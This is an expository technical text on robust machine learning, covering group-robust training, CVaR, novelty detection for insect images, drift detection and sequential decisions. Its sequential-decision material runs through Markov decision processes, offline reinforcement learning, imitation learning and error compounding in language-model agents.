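### Robustness and regularisation

Some robust problems turn out to be familiar training methods. Dietterich describes a result that Huan Xu, Constantine Caramanis and Shie Mannor published in 2009 for linear support vector machines. These classifiers use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)), where y is 1 or −1 and w contains the weights. Suppose an adversary can move each patient's measurements xᵢ by δᵢ, as long as the distances add up to no more than λ. Then training against the adversary is equivalent to minimising

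Σ L(yᵢ, xᵢ) + λ‖w‖.

Moving a patient's measurements by a distance d can raise the hinge loss by at most d‖w‖, so a total budget of λ can raise the total loss by at most λ‖w‖. The adversary achieves this maximum by using the entire budget on one patient whose loss is already positive. Such a patient always exists if no straight boundary separates the two classes. With weights of 0.6 and 0.8, ‖w‖ is 1, so a budget of 5 adds 5 to the total loss.

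Long and colleagues cite similar results for logistic regression and the lasso, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values. In these cases, a developer who chooses a penalty by trial and error is also choosing how much measurement error to prepare for. In the support vector machine result, the adversary changes the measurements but not the diagnoses, so the penalty offers no particular protection against a change in prevalence.

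### Group-robust training

If developers know which groups a model might fail on, they can restrict the adversary to changing how common those groups are. The worst mixture of groups consists entirely of the group with the highest average loss, so the training problem becomes

minimise over h the maximum over groups g of the average loss in g.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested this on three datasets with misleading patterns. In Waterbirds, an artificial set of bird photographs, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land, so a network can do well on average by relying on the background. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs in which few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows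 from another or contradicts it, and words such as "never" usually accompany a contradiction.

At first the method helped little, because large networks classified nearly every training example correctly, including those in the rarest group. That left almost no training loss for the adversary to exploit. On CelebA, accuracy on new images from the worst group was 41.1% with both ordinary and group-robust training, though on Waterbirds group-robust training raised it from 60.0% to 76.9%.

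The method worked much better when Sagawa and colleagues stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. On Waterbirds, with a weight penalty 10,000 times as strong as usual, worst-group accuracy was 84.6% with group-robust training but only 21.3% with ordinary training, which favored the common groups. The networks still overfitted small groups more than large ones, so the researchers added C/√n_g to the loss of each group of n_g examples, where C is an adjustable constant. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

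They also compared the method with simple reweighting, which samples every group equally often. The table gives the best results after tuning each method.

| Data | Average, ordinary | Average, reweighted | Average, group-robust | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, reweighted | Worst group, group-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
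| CelebA | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On the two image problems, reweighting produced most of the improvement. It failed on MultiNLI because equal sampling doesn't account for how hard each group is. Group-robust training instead raises a group's weight whenever its loss is high, and takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

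Later work strengthened the case for the simple methods. In 2022 Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson retrained only the last layer of ordinarily trained networks, using a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. Worst-group accuracy was about 93% on Waterbirds, 88% on CelebA and 75% on MultiNLI. The Waterbirds networks had evidently learned to recognise the birds as well as the backgrounds, but the last layer had given the backgrounds too much weight. A developer who already has a trained network and some examples with group labels should probably try this method first, because it needs little computation.

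### Too much caution and the wrong shift

Preparing for the worst case can lead to bad decisions in ordinary cases. Suppose a score adds up ten measurements, each of which may be 1 too high or 1 too low. An unrestricted adversary makes all ten errors point the same way and shifts the score by 10. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance that all ten go in the harmful direction is 1 in 1,024. Dietterich describes the usual remedy of giving the adversary a limited budget. With a budget of 3, for example, the score can shift by at most 3. A developer can solve the problem for several budgets to see how much average performance is lost at each level of protection.

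A set of shifts large enough to contain the real one may also contain a worse one in the opposite direction. When the clinic moves to the region with 2% prevalence, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old frequencies of disease is about 0.051. A prevalence of 21% is about as far from the original 10%. If the clinic prepares for any label shift within that distance, the worst case is 21%, and the best of its three simple policies is still to treat the patients who get the higher score, with a guaranteed risk of at most about 0.37 per person. The guarantee holds in the new region, but treating nobody is the better policy there.

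The set may also leave out the shift that actually occurs. Group-robust training covers only mixtures of the groups in the training data, and a new hospital's patients may not be such a mixture. Sagawa and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy could remain high when the groups were imperfectly specified, but their tests used the same underlying data sets. CVaR can't account for a disease that never appears in the records, because multiplying a probability of zero by 1/a leaves it at zero.

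### CVaR or a risk-averse utility

A person who maximises expected utility has no reason to use CVaR if her losses correctly measure how bad each outcome is for her. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, a loss of 50 already includes her dislike of disasters, and CVaR would count that dislike twice. If the 50 is a sum of money, and losing it would be more than 50 times as bad for her as losing 1, she should replace it with a higher number in the loss table. Under the Bayes decision rule, she chooses the sure loss once that number exceeds 91.

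CVaR also violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition. Suppose there is a 90% chance that she won't have to choose and will lose nothing. At a = 0.1, planning to take the gamble now has a CVaR of 0.59, and planning to take the sure loss has a CVaR of 1. Minimizing CVaR therefore means planning to take the gamble, but taking the sure loss if she does have to choose.

A risk-averse utility avoids this reversal. One example ranks actions by

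λ ln E[e^(L/λ)],

where a smaller λ means more caution. With λ = 20, the gamble scores 2.2 and the sure loss scores 1. With a very large λ, the gamble's score is close to its expected loss of 0.59. Rockafellar shows that the same expression equals the highest value of E_Q[L] − λD(Q, P) over all distributions Q. Maximising this particular expected utility is therefore the same as preparing for wrong probabilities, with a penalty for straying too far from the original ones. *Distributionally Robust Optimization: A Review* (2019) describes a broader link of this kind between divergence-based sets and measures derived from utility.

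The case for CVaR is partly practical, since a committee may be able to agree to limit the average loss in the worst 5% of cases when it can't agree on a utility function. But the committee has to decide what counts as one case, and this can change which policy CVaR favours. At 10%, CVaR favours treating everybody if each patient is a case, but treating the 300 if a case is the total loss over a batch of 1,000 independent patients. Over such batches, treating the 300 has a mean loss of 300 and an average loss of about 350 in the worst 10% of batches, compared with 900 and about 920 for treating everybody. Good and bad luck largely cancel out over a batch, though they wouldn't if the model were wrong about many patients in the same way. Rockafellar considers expected values suitable mainly when luck does cancel out.

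### Sets of probabilities

Another response to doubtful probabilities is to keep a set of them, called a credal set. As in the earlier example of belief functions, a doctor might say only that a patient's probability of disease is between 0.05 and 0.25.

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment shows why a single probability may not describe what people believe. One urn contains 50 red and 50 blue balls, and another contains red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. If they had a single probability of red for the second urn, it would have to be below 0.5 to explain their choice when red wins and above 0.5 to explain their choice when blue wins. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's 1989 theory explains both choices by judging each bet by its lowest expected utility across a set of probabilities. Kuhn and colleagues also cite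 brain studies and experiments with monkeys as evidence of this aversion to unknown odds, but these show only that the aversion is common, not that it is rational.

For the doctor's patient, the expected loss from treatment is highest at a probability of 0.05, where it is 0.95. The expected loss from no treatment is highest at 0.25, where it is 2.25. Under the cautious rule, the doctor therefore treats. A less demanding rule rejects an action only if another is at least as good for every probability in the set and better for some. This rule rejects neither action in favor of the other, because no treatment is better below 0.1 and treatment is better above it. But if the clinic can refer the patient to the specialist, at a loss of 0.45, referral is at least as good as both throughout the range, so the doctor can act without settling on a single probability.

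Credal sets are harder to use in large models. Dietterich describes credal networks, which replace the single numbers in a belief network with sets, but exact calculation is generally intractable. Evidence may also fail to narrow a set that starts too wide. For example, a clinic may be unsure whether people over 80 have a 0.05 or a 0.4 probability of disease, and its set may include every prior weight on 0.4 from 0 to 1. After 30 healthy patients, the set is just as wide, because a prior weight of exactly 1 never changes and weights close enough to 1 hardly do. If the prior weights range only from 0.1 to 0.9, the same evidence reduces the highest weight to about one in 100,000.

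## Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A program can try to recognise that an input is unlike its training examples and pass it to a person, with the usual drawbacks of abstaining. This can help when a patient has a disease that is missing from the model's list of outcomes, because neither reweighting the records nor preparing for the worst mixture of known patients will add the disease to that list.

### Leaves among the insects

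The US Environmental Protection Agency surveys the insects in freshwater streams every year to monitor the health of the water. Experts must identify each specimen at least to genus, which is slow. Dietterich and his group at Oregon State University therefore trained a computer vision system to identify 54 taxonomic groups of stoneflies, caddisflies and mayflies from photographs. Dietterich's *AI in Open Worlds* (2024) reports that the system was about 90% accurate on those groups.

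Real samples also contain leaves, twigs and other species. The system could not label an item "none of these", because a classifier's probabilities must sum to 1 over the categories it was trained on. All 54 categories were insects, so the system always gave a leaf an insect's name.

The group hoped that leaves and unknown species would at least get low probabilities, so it tried rejecting every image on which the classifier had low confidence. The equal error rate was above 20%, meaning that at the threshold where the two error rates were equal, the system rejected more than 20% of the known insects and accepted more than 20% of the novel objects. If 100 of 1,000 specimens were novel and both error rates were 20%, the system would reject 80 novel specimens and 180 known ones, and give the other 20 novel specimens a wrong name.

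Adding a 55th category called "other" would help only with the kinds of objects the developers thought to photograph, and there are about 76,000 species of freshwater insects worldwide.

### Five kinds of detector

A novelty detector gives each input a score for how unfamiliar it is and rejects inputs whose score passes a threshold. The simplest score uses the **maximum class probability**. The insect group's rejection rule resembled this method. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) found that a threshold on this probability helped somewhat but did not solve the problem of images made to fool a network.

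One weakness of this score is that softmax uses only the differences between a network's raw scores, or logits. Suppose a network gives a mayfly image logits of 11, 9 and 9 for three taxa, and gives a leaf image 1, −1 and −1. The highest probability is 0.79 for both images. The **maximum logit** is 11 for the mayfly and 1 for the leaf, so a detector based on it can separate the two.

**Distance** detectors use the network's features, the numbers it calculates from an image just before the logits. A nearest-neighbour detector measures how far a new image's features are from those of the closest training images. The local outlier factor also accounts for how tightly packed those neighbours are. The Mahalanobis method fits a normal distribution to each category's features and measures the distance to the nearest category mean, relative to the spread of the features.

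**Density models** estimate how probable a set of features is under the training distribution. OpenHybrid, for example, trains one together with a classifier and treats low density as a sign of novelty.

**Reconstruction error** dates back at least to NavLab, a self-driving van of the early 1990s. Its network predicted the steering angle and also tried to reproduce the camera image. A poor copy was a warning not to trust the steering. Modern versions compress an image and rebuild it, but a network with too much capacity learns to rebuild any image, including novel ones. Dietterich says very few people can get this method to work.

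He also reports a comparison by Risheek Garrepalli on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, with 80 classes treated as known and 20 as novel. Here the AUC is the probability that a random image from the novel classes is scored as more unfamiliar than a random image from the known ones.

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.72 |
| Entropy of the class probabilities | 0.68 |
| Maximum class probability | 0.67 |
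| Isolation forest (a fast approximation to distance) | 0.51 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.44 |

The two distance-based methods did no better than guessing. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, found the same pattern in five tests, with AUCs of 0.73 to 0.88 for the maximum logit and 0.45 to 0.63 for the Mahalanobis method.

### Missed novelties and false alarms

Lowering the threshold for rejection catches more novel inputs but also rejects more familiar ones. In another of Dietterich's tests, a detector trained on the letters A and B had to recognise the other 24 letters as novel. To miss fewer than 5% of the novel letters, it had to reject half of the As and Bs.

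Choosing the best threshold requires an estimate of how common novelties are, even when the losses from both kinds of error are known exactly. Suppose a laboratory can set its detector either to miss 20% of novel specimens and reject 20% of known ones, or to miss 5% and reject 50%. If 100 of 1,000 specimens are novel, the second setting catches 15 more of them but raises 270 more false alarms, so it is better only if a missed novelty is more than 18 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 10 of the 1,000 are novel, a missed novelty has to be more than 198 times as bad.

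### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis to explain why the maximum logit works better than distance. A network learns features that help distinguish the known categories, and each logit is a weighted sum of those features. A novel object contains fewer of the patterns that activate them, so all its logits tend to be low. According to the hypothesis, the network detects the absence of known features rather than the presence of new ones. A network that wasn't trained on elephants may reject one because its head lacks the features of any known animal, while the trunk and tusks contribute nothing.

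This would explain why distance methods failed. In a network trained on six classes, known images activated about ten features above a certain level, while novel images activated only about six. Because their features were weaker, the novel images mostly lay near the centre of the feature space, surrounded by the known classes, so they were not outliers.

To test the idea more directly, Dietterich and Guyer blurred the objects in photographs and recorded which features changed. They used these features to explain why novel images had lower logits than known ones. For the image with the lowest maximum logit, the shortfall was about 7.5. Weaker responses from features that normally support the predicted class accounted for 6.2 of this, while features whose presence counts against the class accounted for only 0.13.

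The hypothesis also implies that hiding part of a known object should make it look novel. When the researchers blurred the known objects, the AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.54. They also expected training on more classes to produce more informative features. Adding 80 auxiliary classes to 10 known ones raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.89, even though the score still used only the 10 known classes. This result is weaker evidence for the hypothesis, because more varied training could improve detection for other reasons.

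If the hypothesis is right, these detectors will predictably miss some unfamiliar inputs. An elephant with wings would pass as an ordinary elephant, and a novel object could go unnoticed beside a familiar one. A novel category that closely resembles a known one activates most of the same features, so the network accepts it with high confidence. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap". Dietterich and Guyer expect only modest gains from measuring model uncertainty with an ensemble, unless its members learn different features.

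### Large pretrained models

Networks pretrained on much larger image collections learn more features, and distance methods now work far better than they did on CIFAR-100. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports an average AUC of 0.92 for nearest-neighbour distance with features from the pretrained network DINOv2. The known categories were those of ImageNet, and the novel images showed plants, scenes and textures. This test was probably easier, because the novel images differ more from the known ones than one CIFAR-100 class differs from another.

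CLIP, which learned from captioned images, can also compare a picture with the names of categories outside the known list. NegLabel, a method that does this, had an average AUC of 0.95 in *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026). But with one of the two error rates held at 5%, the other was 1% for photographs of plants and 40% for textures. Adding a multimodal language model seems to help little on ImageNet. In *Vision Also You Need* (2026), it raised the AUC by less than 0.003 over an earlier method.

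Many of these "novel" categories are probably not novel to CLIP, whose training images came from the web. *ICONIC-444* (2026) found that CLIP did poorly at both naming known categories and detecting novel ones in specialised industrial images. Models of this kind can also only assign names from a supplied list, which *TerraIncognita* (2025) identifies as a source of bias towards known categories.

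New insect species remain hard to detect because they may differ from known ones only in small details. Chen, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Insect*, built a benchmark for detecting novel species. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUBE*, used its Central American data to test a detector that learns a separate boundary for each known species. They trained the detector with auxiliary species as examples of insects that resemble a known species but belong to a different one.

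On novel species from Barro Colorado Island in Panama, Tan and colleagues' detector had an AUC of 0.961, the best of the methods compared. A recent version of the Mahalanobis method reached 0.909, so distance in feature space is no longer useless. When set to catch 95% of the novel insects, however, Tan and colleagues' detector also rejected 16.1% of the known ones. If 1% of 10,000 specimens were novel, it would correctly reject 95 and wrongly reject about 1,590, so about one rejection in eighteen would be of a novel species.

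Much of the improvement came from the auxiliary species. For novel species from the same region as the known ones, training without auxiliary species gave an AUC of 0.929. Adding a simple penalty for classifying auxiliary species as known ones raised the AUC to 0.949, and the complete method raised it to 0.958. A version that also used the location of each photograph did slightly better in that test but worse on the island, where it rejected 19.5% of known insects when set to catch 95% of novel ones.

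### A guarantee from unlabelled data

A laboratory can easily limit false alarms by scoring known specimens that it kept out of training and setting the threshold so that 5% of them score above it. About 5% of new specimens from known taxa will then score above it too, by the ranking argument behind conformal prediction. Limiting missed novelties is harder, because the laboratory has no labelled examples of them.

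Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, solved this for a laboratory that has two sets of data. One contains only known taxa. The other is an unlabelled sample from real use, in which a fraction α of specimens are novel. Let F₀(t), F_m(t) and F_a(t) be the fractions of known, mixed and novel specimens with a score of at most t. Then

F_m(t) = (1 − α) F₀(t) + α F_a(t),

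and therefore

F_a(t) = [F_m(t) − (1 − α) F₀(t)] / α.

Suppose α is 0.1, and 80% of known specimens and 72.5% of mixed ones score at most t. Then F_a(t) = (0.725 − 0.9 × 0.8) / 0.1 = 0.05, so a threshold of t misses 5% of the novelties. The laboratory has estimated this rate without identifying any novel specimens. But the estimate is sensitive to small errors. If the 72.5% were really 73%, the missed rate would be 10%.

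Liu and colleagues proved how much data is enough to make the estimate reliable. For a target of 5% missed novelties and 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 10%, their theorem requires about 7,900 specimens in each set when α is 0.5, 315,000 when α is 0.1, and 35 million when α is 0.01. These sets are much larger than necessary. In a simulation with α = 0.1 and 10,000 examples in each set, the method was set to detect 98% of novelties and detected 97.5% on average.

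As with conformal prediction, the guarantee holds even for a poor detector, but a poor detector causes more false alarms. On six standard data sets, the method wrongly rejected between 3.6% and 26.9% of known examples.

The laboratory doesn't need to know α exactly, because an upper bound preserves the guarantee for any detector that tends to give novelties higher scores. But the bound has to be tight, because overstating α by at most 0.01 raised the false-alarm rate by 1 to 34 percentage points in the researchers' tests.

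The unlabelled data alone can't supply this bound. If half of the novel insects get exactly the same scores as known ones, a sample with 10% novelties looks the same as one with 5%. Dietterich's *(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2021) describes ways to estimate a lower bound on α under reasonable assumptions, but the guarantee requires an upper bound. An expert could provide one by examining a random sample. If 50 of 500 specimens are novel, α is below about 12% with 95% confidence.

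The guarantee also assumes that future novel inputs come from the same distribution as those in the mixed sample, although their share may change. It therefore doesn't cover a kind of object that first appears after the sample was collected, or inputs that an opponent designs to escape detection.

### When detection cannot be learned

Without a sample that contains novelties, a detector must rely on assumptions about how they differ from known inputs. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved that no method can learn to detect every possible kind of novelty, however many known examples it has. One obstacle is that novelties can overlap with known inputs. If a second disease produces the same blood values as the disease the clinic screens for, no detector can separate them using those values.

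Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that a lack of overlap between known and novel inputs isn't enough for reliable detection either. Any finite set of records leaves gaps, and an input in a gap could be either novel or a known kind that the records happen to lack. The records fit both possibilities, so no method can be right in both cases.

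Detection becomes possible if novelties lie at least some known distance τ from every known input. The detector can then accept anything less than τ from a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts a novelty, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill the region of known inputs. If that region has a limited size, then for any desired error rate, a fixed number of examples is enough. Garov and Chaudhuri also proved that detection is learnable when known and novel inputs do not overlap and the probability density of either kind is sufficiently smooth.

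They suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have such helpful properties. But a developer can't confirm from known examples alone that the next unfamiliar input will be far from them. A network can also remove the separation by giving a new species and a known one the same features, even when their photographs differ.

### Alarms on a stream of inputs

Detecting that the inputs as a whole have changed is easier than deciding whether one input is novel. Suppose a laboratory's detector rejects 20% of known specimens and 80% of novel ones. If the share of novel specimens rises from zero to 10%, the rejection rate rises from 20% to 26%. Only 31% of the rejected specimens are novel, so a single rejection is weak evidence of novelty. Among 2,000 specimens, however, the expected number of rejections rises from 400 to 520, and an increase that large is very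 unlikely to happen by chance.

A standard method compares the most recent k inputs with the k before them, using a two-sample test, which checks whether two samples could come from the same distribution. The test can compare the inputs' features or, as here, just their rejection rates. With k = 2,000, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 2,000), or about 0.013. Suppose the laboratory sounds an alarm when the recent rate exceeds the earlier one by three standard errors, or 0.038. After d specimens from the changed stream, the expected difference is 0.06 × d/2,000, which reaches 0.038 at d ≈ 1,265, a little over six days at 200 specimens a day. By then, about 126 novel specimens have arrived, and the detector has accepted about 25 of them.

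Smaller windows detect large changes sooner but can miss small ones. With k = 500, the alarm requires a difference of 0.076, more than the 0.06 that this change produces on average. Windows of any size can detect an abrupt change only for a limited time. With windows of 2,000, both contain only the new mixture once 4,000 specimens have arrived since the change, so the expected difference returns to zero.

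The cumulative sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total instead of using fixed windows. In this example, each rejection adds ln(0.26/0.20) = 0.262 and each acceptance subtracts ln(0.80/0.74) = 0.078, but the total never goes below zero. With an alarm level of 9.2, false alarms occur on average at most once in 10,000 specimens. After the change, the total rises by about 0.0105 per specimen, so the delay is about 9.2 / 0.0105, or 875 specimens. The amounts added and subtracted depend on the rejection rate rising from 20% to 26%, so the laboratory has to guess the new rate in advance.

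An alarm doesn't show which specimens are novel or what caused the change. A dirty camera lens could raise the rejection rate as much as a new species. If the screening clinic monitored the share of patients with high scores, an influx of older patients or a second disease with similar blood values could set off the alarm, and the clinic could tell which had happened only from new diagnoses.

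## Decisions in sequence

So far the clinic has made a single decision about each patient. If it sees the same patient every month, each decision also affects her condition at later visits, and therefore the data the clinic collects.

### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process describes such a problem by its states, its actions, the loss for each action in each state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The next state does not depend on anything earlier, so the current state has to include whatever matters from the past. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected total loss from that state onwards, usually with later losses discounted by a factor γ per step.

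Richard Bellman showed in the 1950s that the lowest achievable value V satisfies

V(s) = min over a of { L(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) }, summed over all next states s′.

Suppose a patient's disease is either in remission or in relapse each month. A relapse lasts one month and has a loss of 9. During remission, the clinic can either give preventive treatment, which has a loss of 1 and rules out a relapse the next month, or wait, which has no immediate loss but leaves a 0.2 probability of relapse. Let γ be 0.9.

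If the clinic always treats during remission, then V(remission) = 1 + 0.9 × V(remission), so V(remission) = 10. A relapse is followed by remission, so V(relapse) = 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18. Waiting for one month and then returning to treatment would have an expected loss of 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 18) = 10.44, which is more than 10, so these values satisfy the Bellman equation and treatment is the best policy. Never treating has an expected loss of about 13.7. A clinic that looked only at the current month's loss would wait, because the loss is 0 for waiting and 1 for treating.

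Larger problems need a computer. Value iteration starts with a value of 0 for every state and applies the right-hand side of the equation repeatedly. After k passes, the values are the lowest expected losses over k months. In this example, waiting is best only when one month remains.

### Hidden states and learning by trial

Often the clinic can't observe the state directly. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the decision-maker keeps a probability for each state and updates these probabilities with Bayes' theorem. After a month without treatment, the patient has a 0.2 probability of having relapsed. Suppose a blood test detects 90% of relapses and wrongly flags 10% of patients in remission. A positive result raises the probability to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) = 0.69, and a negative one lowers it to about 0.03.

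The Bellman equation still applies if we treat these probabilities as the state. Testing becomes another action with its own loss. But even two hidden states give infinitely many possible probabilities, so exact solutions are practical only for small problems.

AI researchers adopted these methods well after operations researchers did. Richard Sutton published temporal-difference learning in 1988, and Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989. Leslie Kaelbling, Michael Littman and Anthony Cassandra brought partially observable models into AI in the 1990s. In *Introduction to This Special Issue* (1999), Haddawy described a surge of interest in decision theory over the previous five years.

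Temporal-difference learning doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. After each step, it moves the estimated value of a state towards the observed loss plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Q-learning does this for each pair of state and action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ L + γ min Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where the minimum is over the next actions a′, and α is a small step size. Suppose the clinic's estimate for waiting is 10, and α is 0.1. If the patient relapses, the target is 0.9 × 18 = 16.2 and the estimate rises to 10.62. If she stays in remission, the target is 9 and the estimate falls to 9.9. The average target is 10.44, the correct value.

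Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the estimates converge to the right values if the step sizes shrink suitably and the learner keeps trying every action in every state, which a clinic can't do with patients.

### Pessimism when learning from logged data

Offline reinforcement learning uses only records of past decisions, so it has most difficulty with actions that rarely appear in them. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and treatment A had an average loss of 0.5 in 1,000 patients, while treatment B had 0.2 in four patients. Choosing the lowest average selects B, but the lowest of several estimates tends to be too low, an effect called the optimizer's curse. The problem gets worse in a sequence of decisions because the Bellman equation takes a minimum at every step and passes any over-optimistic estimate back to earlier states.

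A pessimistic learner compares upper limits on the losses instead. By Hoeffding's inequality, the 95% upper limits are 0.54 for A and 0.81 for B, so the learner chooses A. An experimenter might reasonably try B, because a trial would also provide information. Conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues published in 2020, applies pessimism to neural networks by penalising high estimated rewards for actions that are absent from the data.

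In 2021 Ying Jin, Zhuoran Yang and Zhaoran Wang proved that a pessimistic learner can do nearly as well as any policy whose actions the records cover well. The learner can't discover a good treatment that doctors never tried. Pessimism about small samples also doesn't correct for hidden reasons behind past decisions. If doctors gave a treatment only to patients with mild disease and the records didn't show severity, even a thousand cases would make the treatment look too good.

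The longer a sequence of decisions is, the harder it is to find past cases that match all of it. If doctors chose at random between two treatments each month for ten months, only about ten out of 10,000 patients would receive exactly the treatments that a new policy recommends.

### Imitation and compounding errors

Imitation learning copies an expert's actions, which avoids the need for losses. Behaviour cloning, its simplest form, trains a classifier on the states the expert visited. A small mistake can cause a distribution shift by taking the learner into a state the expert never visited, where another mistake is more likely.

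Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits, and the loss per step is at most 1. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved that over T steps the learner's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100, or a mistake at every step. This can happen because the 1% is an average over steps. A learner that always errs on the first step and never on the other 99 has a 1% error rate on the expert's states, but if the first error is irreversible, it spends all 100 steps off course.

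*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a worst-case sequence-prediction example by Matti Kääriäinen. By his formula, the same error rate leads to about 29 mistakes in 100 steps.

Their remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), starts by training a policy on the expert's runs. The policy then acts, and the expert records what he would have done in each state the policy reaches. DAgger adds these labels to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats. If the final policy has a 1% error rate in the states it visits itself, it makes about 100 × 0.01 = 1 mistake in a 100-step run.

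The guarantee for other losses depends on how well the expert can recover. If one wrong action adds at most u to the expert's later losses, the learner's excess loss is at most uTε, plus a constant for imperfect training. The value of u is small when a car drifts within its lane, but it can be as large as T when the car drives off a cliff, which makes the bound quadratic in T again. DAgger also needs an expert who is available to label new states and can judge situations he would normally avoid. In a clinic, collecting those states would mean letting a partly trained policy treat patients.

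Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that expert records alone can sometimes be enough to avoid quadratic growth. The result applies to learners trained with log loss whose candidate policies include the expert's. Suppose, for example, that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and that the expert's policy is one of a million candidates. Applied to whole runs, the earlier bound for perfect rules shows that 840 recorded runs give 95% confidence that any candidate matching all of them will depart from the expert in at most 2% of new runs, however long they are. Over 100 steps, the expected excess loss is then at most 2.

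In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not make imitation worse. They also proved that consulting the expert during training can't improve on this result without further assumptions, but they acknowledged that it probably helps in practice, where a learner may, for example, be unable to represent the expert's policy exactly.

Continuous actions, such as steering angles, are harder to copy because a learner almost never matches them exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) that errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems where disturbances normally die out. An error that grows by 10% per step is nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. The proof uses two systems that a learner can't distinguish using the expert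 records. Each system has its own expert, and copying the other system's expert makes it unstable.

The result covers offline reinforcement learning as well as behaviour cloning, if the learned policy is smooth and has no complicated randomness. In one simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, applying no control eventually did better than every learned policy. The best learned policies planned several actions at a time and carried them out without checking the state in between. Sufficiently varied expert data can also prevent the problem. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies.

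### Language-model agents

A language-model agent runs commands or uses other tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and no error can be corrected, a task of T steps succeeds with probability p^T. The chance of completing the task falls to one half at about 69 steps when p is 99%, and at about 693 steps when p is 99.9%.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found that the error rate per step isn't constant. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. Most models almost always got the first step right, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of the models tested without step-by-step reasoning, completed fewer than half of its runs correctly beyond 15 turns. When the researchers inserted errors into a model's earlier answers,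 its later answers became less accurate, and this happened with larger models too.

Models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected. GPT-5 could carry out over 2,100 steps in a single turn with a 50% chance of success, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. If the error rate were constant, GPT-5's result would imply roughly one error in 3,000 steps. The task supplied the plan and the facts, so these figures are weak evidence about agents that have to find out what to do.

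*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applied DAgger to agents that repair software. A larger teacher model took over some of the turns, less often as training went on, and supplied the correct action for every turn. Without this help, a weak student model may fail too early to reach the later stages of a task. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, students with 4 and 8 billion parameters solved 27.3% and 29.8%, 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than with the best other training method.

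That other method also trained the students on their own runs, so the gains don't measure the full benefit of that training. They are also modest, at one and three tasks on the 100 held out from the training collection. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) uses a simpler arrangement, in which the student starts each task and the expert finishes it.

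An agent should also become more cautious when errors carry larger penalties. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) tests this on multiple-choice questions by varying the points for right and wrong answers. In its strictest setting, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 8, so if refusing scores 0, an agent should answer only when its confidence is above 8/9.

Such a threshold isn't enough for a sequence of actions. An agent that takes 20 independent steps, each with an 8/9 probability of being right, gets all of them right less than 10% of the time. It needs to consider how later steps depend on the current one, and whether it could undo a mistake.

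### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. If D(θ) is the data distribution that results from using a model with parameters θ, the model's performative risk is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ),

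where ℓ is the loss. Changing the model changes both the predictions and the data that test them.

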